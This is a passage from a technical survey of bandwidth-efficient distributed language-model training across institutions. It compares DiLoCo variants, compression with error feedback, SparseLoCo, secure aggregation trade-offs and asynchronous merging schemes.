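The interval between merges must be long enough for the slow links and short enough to limit drift between replicas. Let H be the number of steps between merges. Each silo also averages gradients among its own chips at every step. Charles and colleagues show that exchanges between silos take up at most half of all communication time if H is at least the bandwidth inside a silo divided by the bandwidth between silos. With 400 Gbit/s inside and 2.5 Gbit/s between silos, this requires at least 160 steps.

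Groups have mostly used trial runs to find how long replicas can train between merges. Douillard and colleagues tried intervals from 50 to 2,000 steps and settled on 500, because perplexity changed little below that and was only 2.9% higher at 1,000 steps than at 50. Charles and colleagues tried 1 to 300 steps and found that longer intervals hurt larger models less. An interval tested on a small model is therefore a cautious choice for a large one.

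The outer learning rate is easier to carry over to larger models. Charles and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters and searched a grid of outer learning rates for each. Above about 335 million parameters, the best value no longer depended on model size, but it rose with the number of replicas (M) and the interval between merges (H). A group can therefore tune it on a small model with less compute, as long as it uses the M and H planned for the large one.

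It makes sense that the best outer learning rate rises with the number of replicas, because a larger rate makes up for a shorter average outer gradient. Khaled and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the replicas' outer gradients, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It fell from about 0.3 with 2 replicas to 0.1 with 16, although every replica drew its text from the same source. If all the outer gradients are equally long, the average of 2 is then about 81% as long as one of them, and the average of 16 only about 40%.

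It is less clear why the best outer learning rate should rise with the interval between merges. Charles and colleagues call this potentially counter-intuitive, since replicas that have drifted further apart would seem to need more caution. Khaled and colleagues saw evidence of the opposite trend at long intervals when they compared outer learning rates of 0.7 and 1.0 on a 150-million-parameter model with four replicas.

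| Steps between synchronisations (H) | Perplexity, outer learning rate 0.7 | Perplexity, outer learning rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.25 | 16.38 |
| 150 | 17.90 | 16.79 |
| 250 | 18.09 | 17.12 |
| 500 | 17.95 | 18.15 |
| 1,000 | 18.16 | 18.75 |
| 2,000 | 18.40 | 18.36 |

The higher rate is clearly better at intervals up to 250 steps, worse at 500 and 1,000, and tied at 2,000. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Charles and colleagues tested intervals only up to 300 steps, before the order changes. The higher rate can also ruin a model. With 400 million parameters and an interval of 50 steps, a rate of 1.0 gave a perplexity above 30, while 0.7 gave 13.71. For intervals of 500 steps or more, the evidence supports the original 0.7 better than it supports extrapolating the upward trend.

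Khaled and colleagues also analysed the outer learning rate mathematically, for simpler problems in which the loss has a single valley and every silo samples the same data. They found that, in the worst case, an outer rate below 1 never speeds up training when the outer optimiser has no momentum. An outer rate above 1 can make up for an inner learning rate that is too small, but no outer rate can make up for one that is too large. DiLoCo's outer rate of 0.7 is consistent with this, because momentum multiplies the effective outer step by 1/(1 − μ), which makes it 7 when μ = 0.9. Their proof needs a stricter condition as the interval between merges grows, which agrees with their results at 500 and 1,000 steps.

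Neither group found a reason to lower the outer learning rate during a run. Douillard and colleagues explain that the inner learning rate already falls over time, so the silos' weights change less in each round and the outer gradients shrink.

### Letting the interval vary

Late in training, the lower inner learning rate makes local steps smaller and replicas drift apart more slowly, so they should be able to train alone for longer and communicate less. Khaled and colleagues proposed raising H as the learning rate falls but did not test it.

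Several older methods, most of them developed for other kinds of network, follow a schedule fixed in advance. The Quadratic Synchronization Rule (QSR) makes the interval between merges inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate quadruples the interval. Another method lengthens the interval by a constant amount each round. Other methods measure how much the replicas differ during the run and synchronise sooner when the difference is large.

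*AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) applies the second approach to DiLoCo. After each round, it calculates the mean squared length of the silos' outer gradients, which measures how far the replicas moved, and a coherence score, which measures how much of that movement survives averaging. The score equals the number of replicas if they all moved identically and is about 1 if their movements were unrelated. For this, the silos exchange only a few hundred bytes of statistics per round, compared with 14 GB for the weights in the four-silo example.

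The controller compares both numbers with their usual values earlier in the same run, after allowing for changes in the inner learning rate. If neither is much worse than usual, it tries a longer interval for one round and keeps it if the numbers stay normal. If either is clearly worse for two rounds in a row, it divides the interval by 1.2. If the deviation is severe, it divides the interval by 1.5 immediately. The interval starts at 500 steps and can vary between 250 and 750.

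AutoLoCo also adjusts the outer optimiser, because a longer interval puts more training into each outer step. Suppose a round contains 1.5 times as much training as a standard one, measured by the sum of its inner learning rates. If a standard round keeps 0.7 of the old momentum, AutoLoCo keeps 0.7^1.5 = 0.59 of it, the fraction that would remain after 1.5 standard rounds. It then raises the outer learning rate, from 0.7 to 1.45 in this case, to make the effective outer step 1.5 times as long.

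He and colleagues tested the method on a model with 215 million parameters, trained on C4 for 50,000 steps with eight simulated workers.

| Method | Synchronisations | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel training | 50,000 | 2.7233 |
| AutoLoCo | 73 | 2.7842 |
| DiLoCo, every 500 steps | 100 | 2.8020 |
| Steadily growing interval | 100 | 2.8694 |
| Quadratic Synchronization Rule | 41 | 2.8793 |

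AutoLoCo synchronised 27% less often than DiLoCo, and its final loss was 0.018 lower. Perplexity was still well above that of data-parallel training, by about 6% for AutoLoCo and 8% for DiLoCo. The two scheduled methods did even worse, but He and colleagues ran them with plain averaging and no outer momentum, so the gap does not show that schedules are worse than measurements.

The run provides little evidence about how well the controller adapts. AutoLoCo raised the interval in five increments, reached its limit of 750 steps about a third of the way through, and stayed there until a short final round. It never had to shorten the interval in response to drift. A fixed interval of 750 steps would have needed only 67 synchronisations, but the experiments did not test one.

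The better loss seems to come from the outer optimiser rather than the timing. In a second experiment with four workers, DiLoCo reached a training loss of 2.8251. Varying the interval alone gave a slightly worse 2.8310, and adjusting the momentum as well gave 2.8484. The loss fell to 2.8116 only with the higher outer learning rate. A larger fixed outer learning rate might have improved ordinary DiLoCo too. All these runs used a single random seed, so differences of one or two hundredths are hard to interpret.

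He and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 16 workers connected over a real network at 1.26 to 1.46 Gbit/s. AutoLoCo synchronised 49 times and finished in 6.5 hours with a test loss of 0.877, while DiLoCo synchronised 65 times and finished in 7.2 hours with a test loss of 0.902. They ran data-parallel training only with eight workers, where AutoLoCo's test loss was within 0.002 of the data-parallel result.

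In the four-silo example, making 27% fewer synchronisations than with one every 500 steps would save about an hour of a 32-hour run over a ring, and more than five hours of a 48-hour run over a central server.

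## How much smaller can each exchange be made?

A longer interval makes exchanges less frequent, but in the four-silo example each one still starts from a 14 GB payload. That payload can also shrink, because an outer gradient remains usable after drastic rounding, and even if silos remove most of its entries, provided that each silo keeps track of what it left out.

### Fewer bits per value

Quantisation replaces each number with the nearest member of a short list of allowed values and sends only its place in the list. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, while 4 bits can distinguish only 16. Douillard and colleagues' Streaming DiLoCo used a 4-bit format with one bit for the sign and three for the exponent, which records little more than a number's sign and its nearest power of two. The replicas still computed their gradients and added up the received updates in 32 bits.

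Reducing each exchanged value from 32 bits to 4 did not affect the results for a model with 500 million parameters. A larger test used a model with 1 billion parameters and merged every 100 steps. Over 25 billion tokens, data-parallel training exchanged 441 TB and reached a loss of 2.67, while the 4-bit method exchanged 1.10 TB and reached 2.66. Over 250 billion tokens, both reached 2.45. The 4-bit method exchanged about 400 times less data because it made 100 times fewer exchanges and used 4 bits per value instead of the usual 16.

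The saving also depends on how the silos exchange their updates. A ring all-reduce adds up chunks as they travel, and a sum of 4-bit numbers no longer fits in 4 bits. The silos can instead pass every compressed update around the ring unchanged and do the adding themselves. In this operation, called an all-gather, each silo sends

data sent per silo = (M − 1) × compressed payload

With four silos and a 3.5 GB compressed payload, each silo sends 10.5 GB in an all-gather. An uncompressed all-reduce takes 21 GB, so fourfold compression only halves the traffic. With eight silos there is no saving, because both methods send 24.5 GB. Douillard and colleagues mostly trained two replicas, for which an all-gather and an all-reduce of the same payload send the same amount of data. Larger federations need stronger compression than 4 bits, or a server that sums the silos' updates.

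### Leaving most values out

Sparsification sends a small share of the entries, called the density, and treats the rest as zero. Random-k picks the entries at random, and top-k picks those with the largest absolute values. The receiver has to know which entries arrived. Identifying one position among 7 billion takes 33 bits, about twice the size of the 16-bit value itself.

Dropping entries without any correction harms the model. Douillard and colleagues found it significantly worse than lowering the precision in the same 500-million-parameter tests, particularly when they dropped entries at random.

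### Error feedback

The usual correction is error feedback. Each silo keeps a buffer *e* of everything it has not yet sent. In each round it adds its new outer gradient Δ to the buffer, compresses the sum, sends the result *s*, and keeps the difference:

*u* = β*e* + Δ

*s* = compress(*u*)

*e*(new) = *u* − *s*

The factor β, at most 1, sets the fraction of the old remainder kept each round. Suppose β is 1 and the model has three parameters. In every round, a silo's outer gradient is (5, 3, −2) and the silo may send only one number.

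| Round | Buffer plus new outer gradient | Sent | Left in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 3, −2) | 5, first place | (0, 3, −2) |
| 2 | (5, 6, −4) | 6, second place | (5, 0, −4) |
| 3 | (10, 3, −6) | 10, first place | (0, 3, −6) |
| 4 | (5, 6, −8) | −8, third place | (5, 6, 0) |

After four rounds the silo has sent 15, 6 and −8 out of true totals of 20, 12 and −8, and the missing 5 and 6 are still in the buffer. Without error feedback it would have sent 5 for the first parameter four times, and the other two parameters would never have moved. Error feedback requires storing one extra number per parameter, and some of the information arrives late.

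Error feedback does not correct for every kind of compression. Smirnova and Kravatskiy (2026), in *Sign compression for Muon*, studied Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across all directions of a weight matrix. They proved that error feedback can fail at any step size when applied to Muon's output but works when applied to the gradient.

### SparseLoCo

Adding top-k and error feedback directly to DiLoCo gives poor results. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.97 on a model with 178 million parameters, but sending only 3.12% of the entries, with error feedback, raised the loss to 3.30. The suspected cause is the outer momentum, which keeps repeating the few large entries that were sent and lets them dominate later updates.

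SparseLoCo, the paper's proposed method, removes the outer momentum and relies on the error-feedback buffer in its place. A buffer that loses only a few entries per round is nearly the same as DiLoCo's running sum of past outer gradients, except that each silo keeps its own. Experiments on a 512-million-parameter model support this. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.760 with outer momentum and 2.868 without it. When each replica kept its own momentum and the replicas averaged the results, the loss was 2.759, as expected from a mathematically identical procedure. Deleting the largest quarter of each replica's momentum after every round gave 2.761, so the buffer can regularly lose its largest entries and still serve as momentum.

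One round of SparseLoCo works as follows.

1. Each silo takes H local AdamW steps and computes its outer gradient.
2. It adds the outer gradient to 0.95 times its error-feedback buffer.
3. It cuts each weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 entries, and all other parameters into runs of 4,096. Within each chunk it selects the largest entries, for example 128 out of 4,096, which is a density of 3.12%.
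4. It quantises the selected values to 2 bits. For each matrix, it divides the range from six standard deviations below the mean to six above into four equal bins. It sends the bin number of each value and a small table with the average value in each bin.
5. It subtracts what it sent from the buffer, so the buffer also catches the rounding errors.
6. All silos average the updates they receive and move the shared model by the average times the outer learning rate.

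During the first 5% of rounds the silos leave the buffer out, which improves the final loss very slightly, from 2.704 to 2.699.

The choice of which entries to send matters most. At a density of 3.12%, the loss was 2.70 with top-k and 2.98 with random-k. Two-bit values did as well as 32-bit ones, but training failed with 1-bit values, reaching a loss of only 4.79. Chunking barely changed the loss (2.72 with it, 2.73 without). Its main benefit is that positions take fewer bits, since a position within a chunk of 4,096 entries needs 12 bits instead of 33. The order of the selected entries doesn't matter, so a good code needs even fewer. SparseLoCo's code uses 8.9 bits per selected entry at a density of 0.78% and 6.6 bits at 3.12%, close to the theoretical minimums of 8.3 and 6.3. At 3.12%, positions still make up about three-quarters of the payload.

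The next table compares the methods on the 512-million-parameter model, which eight replicas trained on 10 billion tokens. DeMo is an earlier method that compresses with top-k and error feedback but exchanges at every step.

| Method | Payload | Exchanges | Total payload per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel AdamW, 16-bit | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.5 TB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
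| DeMo, 0.78% density | 10.0 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% density | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% density | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

At 3.12% density, each payload is 60 times smaller than a 16-bit gradient, and the whole run sends about 890 times less data than data-parallel training. The loss is within 0.01 of the data-parallel result.

That result held roughly across the sizes tested. The last model in the next table is a mixture-of-experts model with 273 million parameters active per token.

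| Model | Data-parallel AdamW | DiLoCo | SparseLoCo | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 million | 2.91 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 3.12% |
| 512 million | 2.69 | 2.76 | 2.70 | 3.12% |
| 2 billion | 2.34 | 2.37 | 2.36 | 6.25% |
| 645 million, mixture of experts | 2.74 | 2.80 | 2.74 | 3.12% |

The two smallest models had eight replicas that merged every 15 steps, far more often than the original DiLoCo's 500. The 2-billion-parameter model had 16 replicas that merged every 50 steps. Its perplexity with SparseLoCo was about 2% worse than with data-parallel training, and SparseLoCo's lead over DiLoCo shrank to 0.01. More replicas also widen the gap with data-parallel training. With 32 replicas merging every 50 steps, a 512-million-parameter model reached 2.88 with SparseLoCo, 2.93 with DiLoCo and 2.69 with data-parallel training.

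These results seem to contradict Douillard and colleagues, who found that dropping entries hurts, but they kept the outer momentum and did not use error feedback. SparseLoCo uses error feedback and removes the outer momentum.

Compression adds only about 0.03% more computation per round and saves time on real links. With about 300 Mbit/s between replicas, SparseLoCo reached DiLoCo's final loss two hours earlier on the 512-million-parameter model. In a run with 8 billion parameters over an internet connection that never exceeded 500 Mbit/s, each exchange took 12 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 minutes of computing. Lidin and colleagues used the same method for Covenant-72B.

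### The four silos again

Suppose the four silos, training a 7-billion-parameter model over 2.5 Gbit/s connections, send only 1% of the entries. The payload would fall from 14 GB to 140 MB only if the positions of those entries took up no space. The next table includes the positions. The first row uses a ring all-reduce, and the others use an all-gather, in which each silo sends three payloads.

| What each silo sends | Bits per entry sent | Payload | Time per synchronisation |
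|---|---|---|---|
| Every value in 16 bits | 16 | 14 GB | 67 s |
| 1% of values, positions not counted | 16 | 140 MB | 1.3 s |
| The same, with 33-bit positions | 49 | 429 MB | 4.1 s |
| The same, with 12-bit positions in chunks | 28 | 245 MB | 2.4 s |
| 2-bit values, with coded positions | about 10.5 | 92 MB | 0.9 s |

Sending 100 times fewer values makes the exchange 16 times faster with the simplest encoding of their positions and 76 times faster with SparseLoCo's coding. This saving multiplies the saving from local steps. A silo that merges every 500 steps with SparseLoCo's compressed payload sends 500 × 76 = 38,000 times less data than one that exchanges uncompressed gradients at every step. Over 100,000 steps, each silo would send 55 GB instead of 2,100 TB.

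The time saved is much less dramatic, as the same run shows.

| Steps between synchronisations (H) | Utilisation, uncompressed | Total time | Utilisation, compressed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 79 days | 53% | 52 hours |
| 15 | 18% | 6.3 days | 94% | 29 hours |
| 100 | 60% | 46 hours | 99% | 28 hours |
| 500 | 88% | 32 hours | 99.8% | 28 hours |

When silos merge every 500 steps, compression saves less than four hours. It is more useful for letting them merge more often. Silos that compress and merge every 15 steps finish sooner than silos that merge every 500 steps without compression, and their replicas have far less time to drift apart between merges.

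Silos that have to use a central server gain most. If the server collects the four compressed updates and forwards to each silo the three it lacks, a synchronisation takes 4.7 seconds instead of 358, and utilisation at 500 steps rises from 58% to 99%.

### Why the factor has a ceiling

A paper can report a larger saving by multiplying the savings from the longest interval and the strongest compression, but updates compress less well after longer intervals. A silo that trains alone for longer learns from more text, and its update spreads over more parameters, so it has to send a larger share of them. The next table shows the best density at each interval for the 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas. Savings are relative to 16-bit data-parallel training. The last two rows assume 2-bit values and the shortest possible code for positions.

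| Steps between synchronisations (H) | Best density | Loss | Saving per exchange | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.12% | 2.70 | 60 times | 890 times |
| 50 | 12.5% | 2.78 | 20 times | 1,000 times |
| 100 | 25% | 2.82 | 12 times | 1,200 times |

Making the interval almost seven times as long raises the total saving by only about a third and makes perplexity 13% worse. A group could keep 0.78% density at 100 steps and report a saving of about 19,000 times, but the loss in that setting was 3.09, which means perplexity was 49% higher than with data-parallel training.

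Storing positions also limits the savings, because each position takes more bits as entries become rarer. Reducing density from 3.12% to 0.78% cuts the number of entries by a factor of four but the payload by a factor of only 3.2. Each silo must also receive the updates of all the others, so in a federation of 16 it receives 15 times the compressed payload. Once synchronisation takes a second out of every few minutes, sending less makes no practical difference to the length of the run.

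### Sharing optimiser states less often

The savings so far concern the weights. DiLoCo keeps each silo's two AdamW moving averages local, but Iacob, Sani and colleagues (2025) argue in *DES-LOC* that averages built from one silo's small batches are noisy, and that a silo joining mid-run has no shared averages to start from. An earlier method, Local Adam, has a convergence proof, but it synchronises both averages along with the weights each round, which triples the payload.

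DES-LOC synchronises the weights and the two averages at different rates. How often an average needs merging depends on how quickly old gradients fade from it. With typical settings, a gradient's weight in the first average halves every 13.5 steps. In the second average, which tracks squared gradients, halving takes 693 steps, or 6,931 in the setting used for many of the experiments. After 256 local steps, almost nothing remains in the first average of what the silos merged into it, and the second has hardly changed, so merging either one frequently achieves little. Iacob and colleagues merge the weights every K steps, the first average every 3K and the second every 6K. The average traffic per round is 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.5 payloads instead of 3. With K = 256, that is about 170 times less than data-parallel training sends.

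DES-LOC was tested on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens. The mean score on four multiple-choice benchmarks was 51.6% for DES-LOC, 51.8% for Local Adam and 53.8% for data-parallel training. Silos that did not share Adam's running averages reached 50.7%, and their model's activations grew worryingly large during training. These silos merged by plain averaging, without DiLoCo's outer momentum, so the comparison does not show that DiLoCo has the same problem.

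DES-LOC halves Local Adam's traffic but sends 50% more than DiLoCo, or 21 GB instead of 14 GB per round in the four-silo example. The extra traffic is mainly useful when participants join or leave during training. In a smaller experiment, Iacob and colleagues doubled the number of workers partway through, and DES-LOC stayed stable. Hospitals that sign a contract and stay to the end have less need for this stability.

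A silo can also leave out parts of the model. In *FoMoE*, Sani, Cao and colleagues (2026) had each silo train and exchange only some of a model's experts, which cut traffic by a factor of up to 1.42 compared with already efficient methods.

### Exchanging only adapters

Fine-tuning allows a much simpler saving. A low-rank adapter freezes a pretrained weight matrix *W* and learns a correction *BA*, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 16, *B* is 4,096 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 4,096. The silos then train and exchange about 131,000 numbers for that matrix instead of 16.8 million.

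Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, with adapters on four such matrices in each. The adapters then hold 16.8 million numbers, or 34 MB at 16 bits, which is 417 times less than 14 GB. All silos send the same entries, so they don't need to send positions, and an ordinary ring all-reduce takes 0.16 seconds. However, averaging the factors is not the same as averaging the corrections. If one silo has *B* = 1 and *A* = 2 and another has *B* = 3 and *A* = 4, the corrections are 2 and 12, which average to 7, while the averaged factors give 2 × 3 = 6.

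Adapters work for fine-tuning because the pretrained weights already contain most of what the model needs, and a small correction in a few directions can be enough. In training from scratch, the frozen weights would be random, and a rank-16 correction would leave a matrix random in all but 16 of its 4,096 directions. ReLoRA, a method for pretraining with adapters, avoids this limit by regularly merging the adapter into the weights and starting a new one, so that many small corrections add up to a large one. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) includes pretraining experiments of this kind, in which versions of Muon generally trained the adapters better than AdamW did. Merging the adapters would need no extra traffic between silos as long as every silo merges the same averaged adapter.

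### The conflict with secure aggregation

Institutions with sensitive data often want to hide their individual updates even from the server that averages them. Secure aggregation does this with random masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose silo A's update is 5 and silo B's is 3. They secretly agree on a random number, say 17. A sends 5 + 17 = 22 and B sends 3 − 17 = −14. The server can't work out either update from these numbers, but they add up to the correct sum, 8. With more silos, every pair agrees on its own masks, one for each entry of the update.

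Top-k breaks this scheme, as *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Ergün, Sami and Güler, 2021) explains. If A sends its first entry and B its second, nothing cancels the 17 in A's entry. The server could remove the mask only by learning it, which would expose the update. In the paper's test on a small image classifier, with 30 participants each sending 10% of their entries, two participants' choices overlapped by about 10% when they chose at random and by about 30% with top-k. The positions are sensitive too. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) cites an attack that inferred private labels from the top-k positions alone.

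Quantisation causes a milder conflict. Masking works on whole numbers of a fixed length, and the sum of the participants' values can overflow that length. Prasad, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling Security and Communication Efficiency in Federated Learning*, calculate that the number of extra bits each value needs is the base-2 logarithm of the number of participants, rounded up. For four silos that is 2 bits, which adds little to a 16-bit value but doubles the size of a 2-bit one. All silos also have to use the same scale for rounding, which rules out SparseLoCo's separate table for each silo.

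The simplest way to combine sparsification with secure aggregation is for every silo to send the same positions. In Prasad and colleagues' version, the server sends everyone the same random seed each round, and every silo uses it to pick the same random entries. The secure-aggregation masks still cancel, and the positions reveal nothing about the data and don't need to be sent. The four silos could send 1% of their entries, at 4 bits each including the room for overflow, in 35 MB. However, random entries gave a loss of 2.98 in the SparseLoCo experiments, compared with 2.70 for top-k, which is a perplexity about 32% higher. Prasad and colleagues report up to 40-fold compression with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they used a different scheme that relies on trusted hardware and tested it on small image and sentiment classifiers.

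Ergün and colleagues let each pair of participants agree on its own random positions, so that the pair's masks always cancel. This cut communication 7.8-fold on one image dataset and 17.9-fold on another. But the privacy protection depends on how many participants contribute to each entry, which sparsification reduces. With 100 participants who each send 10%, an entry combines about ten updates. With four silos that each send 1%, most entries receive nothing and the rest usually combine only two updates, so either silo could subtract its own value and read the other's.

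Cryptographers have also tried to hide top-k updates, including the positions of their entries. In Clover, a system by Xu and colleagues, each silo splits its values and positions among three servers, which together compute the sum without any of them seeing an individual update. The institutions have to find three operators that will not collude. Some of the main speed tests combined 100 updates of 100,000 entries each, but an update for a 7-billion-parameter model is 70,000 times as long.

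*Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Tang, Zhu and Tang, 2026) presents a scheme that needs no server. Each participant shuffles its positions with a secret permutation and masks its values, so the others can reconstruct only the sum. Accuracy stayed close to that of full updates at 1% density, but the scheme is poorly suited to large models. Before each aggregation, the participants have to share the permutation as a table with one row and one column per parameter, or 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries for 7 billion parameters. Afterwards, each participant also broadcasts a message to remove the masks. With four silos, one of which may be dishonest, that message is at least a third as long as the full model.

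Other solutions compress updates in a way that preserves addition. In *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), all participants shorten their updates by multiplying them by the same random matrix. The sum of the shortened updates equals the shortened sum, so the server can add them in encrypted form. Adapters also suit secure aggregation because every silo sends values for the same entries and the server only has to add them.

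For pretraining, the safest option today is probably to send every entry in fewer bits. With evenly spaced 4-bit values and 2 extra bits to prevent overflow, the four silos' payload falls from 14 GB to 5.25 GB. A synchronisation through the server takes 134 seconds instead of 358, and utilisation at 500 steps rises from 58% to 79%. With SparseLoCo and no secure aggregation, utilisation would be 99%.

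## How can institutions avoid waiting for one another?

Merging rarely and compressing updates both reduce the data that silos send, but every silo must still finish its steps before any can continue. Suppose one of the four silos has slower chips, so its steps take 1.25 seconds while the others' take 1 second. If they merge every 500 steps, the three fast silos wait 125 seconds each round, almost twice the 67 seconds an uncompressed exchange takes. If one silo goes offline, the other three have to stop as well.

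DiLoCo's traffic also comes in bursts. The four silos' 2.5 Gbit/s links carry nothing for 500 seconds and then run at full speed for 67. If the silos spread the 21 GB evenly over the 500 seconds of computing, links of 0.34 Gbit/s would be enough. Merging less often cuts total traffic but not the peak, because each merge still moves a full set of parameters at once. On a shared campus connection, a burst slows other users. It can also disturb machines that answer users' requests between training steps, so Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Sync Is Safe*, schedule merges for quiet moments.

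### Sending the model in pieces

Streaming DiLoCo, the method of Douillard and colleagues from the previous section, flattens these bursts as well as using 4-bit compression. It divides the model into fragments of three layers and merges them at different times. With two fragments and an interval of 100 steps, one fragment merges at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still gets 100 local steps between merges and total traffic stays the same, but each transfer is smaller. Splitting a 24-layer model with 1 billion parameters into eight fragments cuts the peak by a factor of eight.

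The silos also keep training while a fragment travels. They send its outer gradient, take a few more local steps and then apply the average. Each silo's copy changes during those steps, so one version of the method sets the fragment halfway between the new shared weights and the silo's own. With a 500-million-parameter model, continuing for up to 10 steps during communication raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend at most five, because more steps barely improved utilisation in their simulation.

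If the four silos' model has 32 layers, a three-layer fragment takes 6.3 seconds to merge over the ring. The silos can keep training for 5 of those seconds by taking five local steps. They would wait about 13 seconds per round instead of 67, and utilisation with 500 steps per round would rise from 88% to 97%.

The next table gives the simulated bandwidth, in Gbit/s, for 95% utilisation when each part of the model merges every 100 steps.

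| Method | 1 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel training | 222.3 | 390.7 |
| DiLoCo | 23.3 | 49.4 |
| DiLoCo with fragments | 16.0 | 11.0 |
| Fragments and overlap | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| Fragments, overlap and 4-bit values | 2.0 | 1.1 |

With overlap, the larger model needs less bandwidth than the smaller one because its steps take longer, so more of the transfer happens during computation. Fragments and overlap help little if a group is satisfied with 50% utilisation. The smaller model needs 1.4 Gbit/s to reach that level with or without them.

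With two replicas, the full method came close to central training, reaching a loss of 2.26 on a model with 4 billion parameters, against 2.25 for data-parallel training. Four replicas did worse, with a loss of 2.73 against 2.67 at 1 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens. Their perplexity was about 6% higher, though the gap shrank to 2% after 250 billion tokens.

The overlap may also depend on exchanging the model in fragments. Koneputugodage and colleagues reimplemented the overlap for whole-model exchanges between eight replicas, and training diverged within 900 steps, even with Streaming DiLoCo's own settings. On their 200 Mbit/s links, one exchange took as long as about 90 steps, so a five-step overlap raised simulated utilisation only from 53% to 54%.

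### Overlapping a whole round

Over slow links, silos need to keep training for a whole round while they exchange updates. The simplest way is to apply each average one round late, but this slows learning because the update is stale, meaning the silos computed it from an older version of the model. Kale and colleagues proposed eager updates, in which each silo replaces its own old contribution to the average with its new one. With four silos, this refreshes only a quarter of the update, and each silo applies a slightly different update.

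*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) lets silos keep training during communication by alternating between two versions of the shared model. While the average from one version is in transit, the silos train from the other, and all of them apply the same averages. LACCO reached a lower loss than the delayed and eager methods on models of up to 500 million parameters with up to 16 replicas. It does not address slow or missing silos.

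Factored Gossip DiLoCo, which Koneputugodage and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives up exact agreement between replicas instead. In gossip averaging, silos pair off at random and each pair averages its numbers. One such exchange among four silos cuts their squared distance from the true average to a third, in expectation. The method splits DiLoCo's merge into a part that runs in the background and a part that blocks training:

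1. Each silo finishes a round with its own weights and immediately starts the next round from them.
2. In the background, the silos average those weights, either all together or in pairs.
3. After H steps, each silo calculates how far it has moved. It may then average this movement with a random partner, and it waits for that exchange.
4. The silo applies the movement to the background average, using the usual outer optimiser.

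Suppose two silos end a round at 1 and 3, so their background average is 2. In the next round, the silo at 1 moves up by 0.5 and the silo at 3 moves down by 0.2. Without momentum, each silo adds its own movement to the average, so they end at 2.5 and 1.8. Their mean of 2.15 is the old average plus the average movement, as in DiLoCo. The silos disagree, but the disagreement does not build up because both apply their movements to the same average.

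Koneputugodage and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, using eight replicas that merged every 100 steps. They measured perplexity in real training but simulated utilisation.

| Method | Blocking exchange | Perplexity | Utilisation at 100 Mbit/s | Utilisation at 200 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel training | all replicas, every step | 14.85 | 1% | 1% |
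| DiLoCo | all replicas | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| Full background average, plus pairs | pairs | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |
| Pairs in the background, plus pairs | pairs | 15.83 | 49% | 66% |
| Full background average only | none | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |

Removing all blocking made perplexity 2.5% worse than DiLoCo's, but in a simulation at 200 Mbit/s it cut a run of 1 trillion tokens from 29 weeks to 16. The perplexity penalty grew with the number of replicas. After 10 billion tokens, it was 4% with eight replicas and 7% with 16. On very slow links, combining both kinds of exchange can make the silos wait twice because the background average does not finish in time.

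The larger benefit for institutions may be more frequent merging. The four silos need 67 seconds per exchange, so a background average would fit inside a round of 100 one-second steps. Ordinary DiLoCo has a utilisation of only 60% at that interval. In the experiments, after 10 billion tokens, a background average every 100 steps gave a perplexity of 19.42, while ordinary DiLoCo merging every 500 steps gave 22.67. A federation that must use a central server could run its 358-second exchange in the background of a 500-step round, which would raise utilisation from 58% to nearly 100%.

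### Carrying on without a slow or missing silo

A background exchange still fails if one participant never finishes its part. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google researchers let each replica, which they call a learner, train on its own clock. A central server, the syncer, merges whatever is ready:

1. After every step, each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
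2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for a minimum number of reports, the quorum. In most experiments the quorum was one.
3. The syncer then waits a little longer for others, during a grace window.
4. It collects the fragment from every learner that reported, merges the copies and takes the outer step.
5. It sends the result to all learners. Each overwrites its own copy on arrival and never stops training to wait for it.

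The experiments used 24 fragments, each merged every 24 steps, so one fragment was sent at every step and each merge had two steps to finish. The grace window uses only spare time within those two steps. If each step takes 1 second, and reaching the quorum and merging take 1 second in total, 1 second is left, and the syncer can use most of it to wait for latecomers.

A learner's weight in the merge is the number of tokens it processed multiplied by its average number of tokens per step. Suppose one learner processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps, and another, which has lost half its chips, processes 12 million in the same 24 steps. Counting tokens in millions, their weights are 24 × 1 = 24 and 12 × 0.5 = 6, so the second learner makes up a fifth of the average. If it had processed its 12 million tokens in 12 full-sized steps, its weight would be 12 and it would make up a third.

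The syncer also averages the lengths and directions of the outer gradients separately, which keeps the merged update from shrinking as learners are added. Using this method for every layer except the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, raised the average text score with 16 learners from 52.7 to 54.5.

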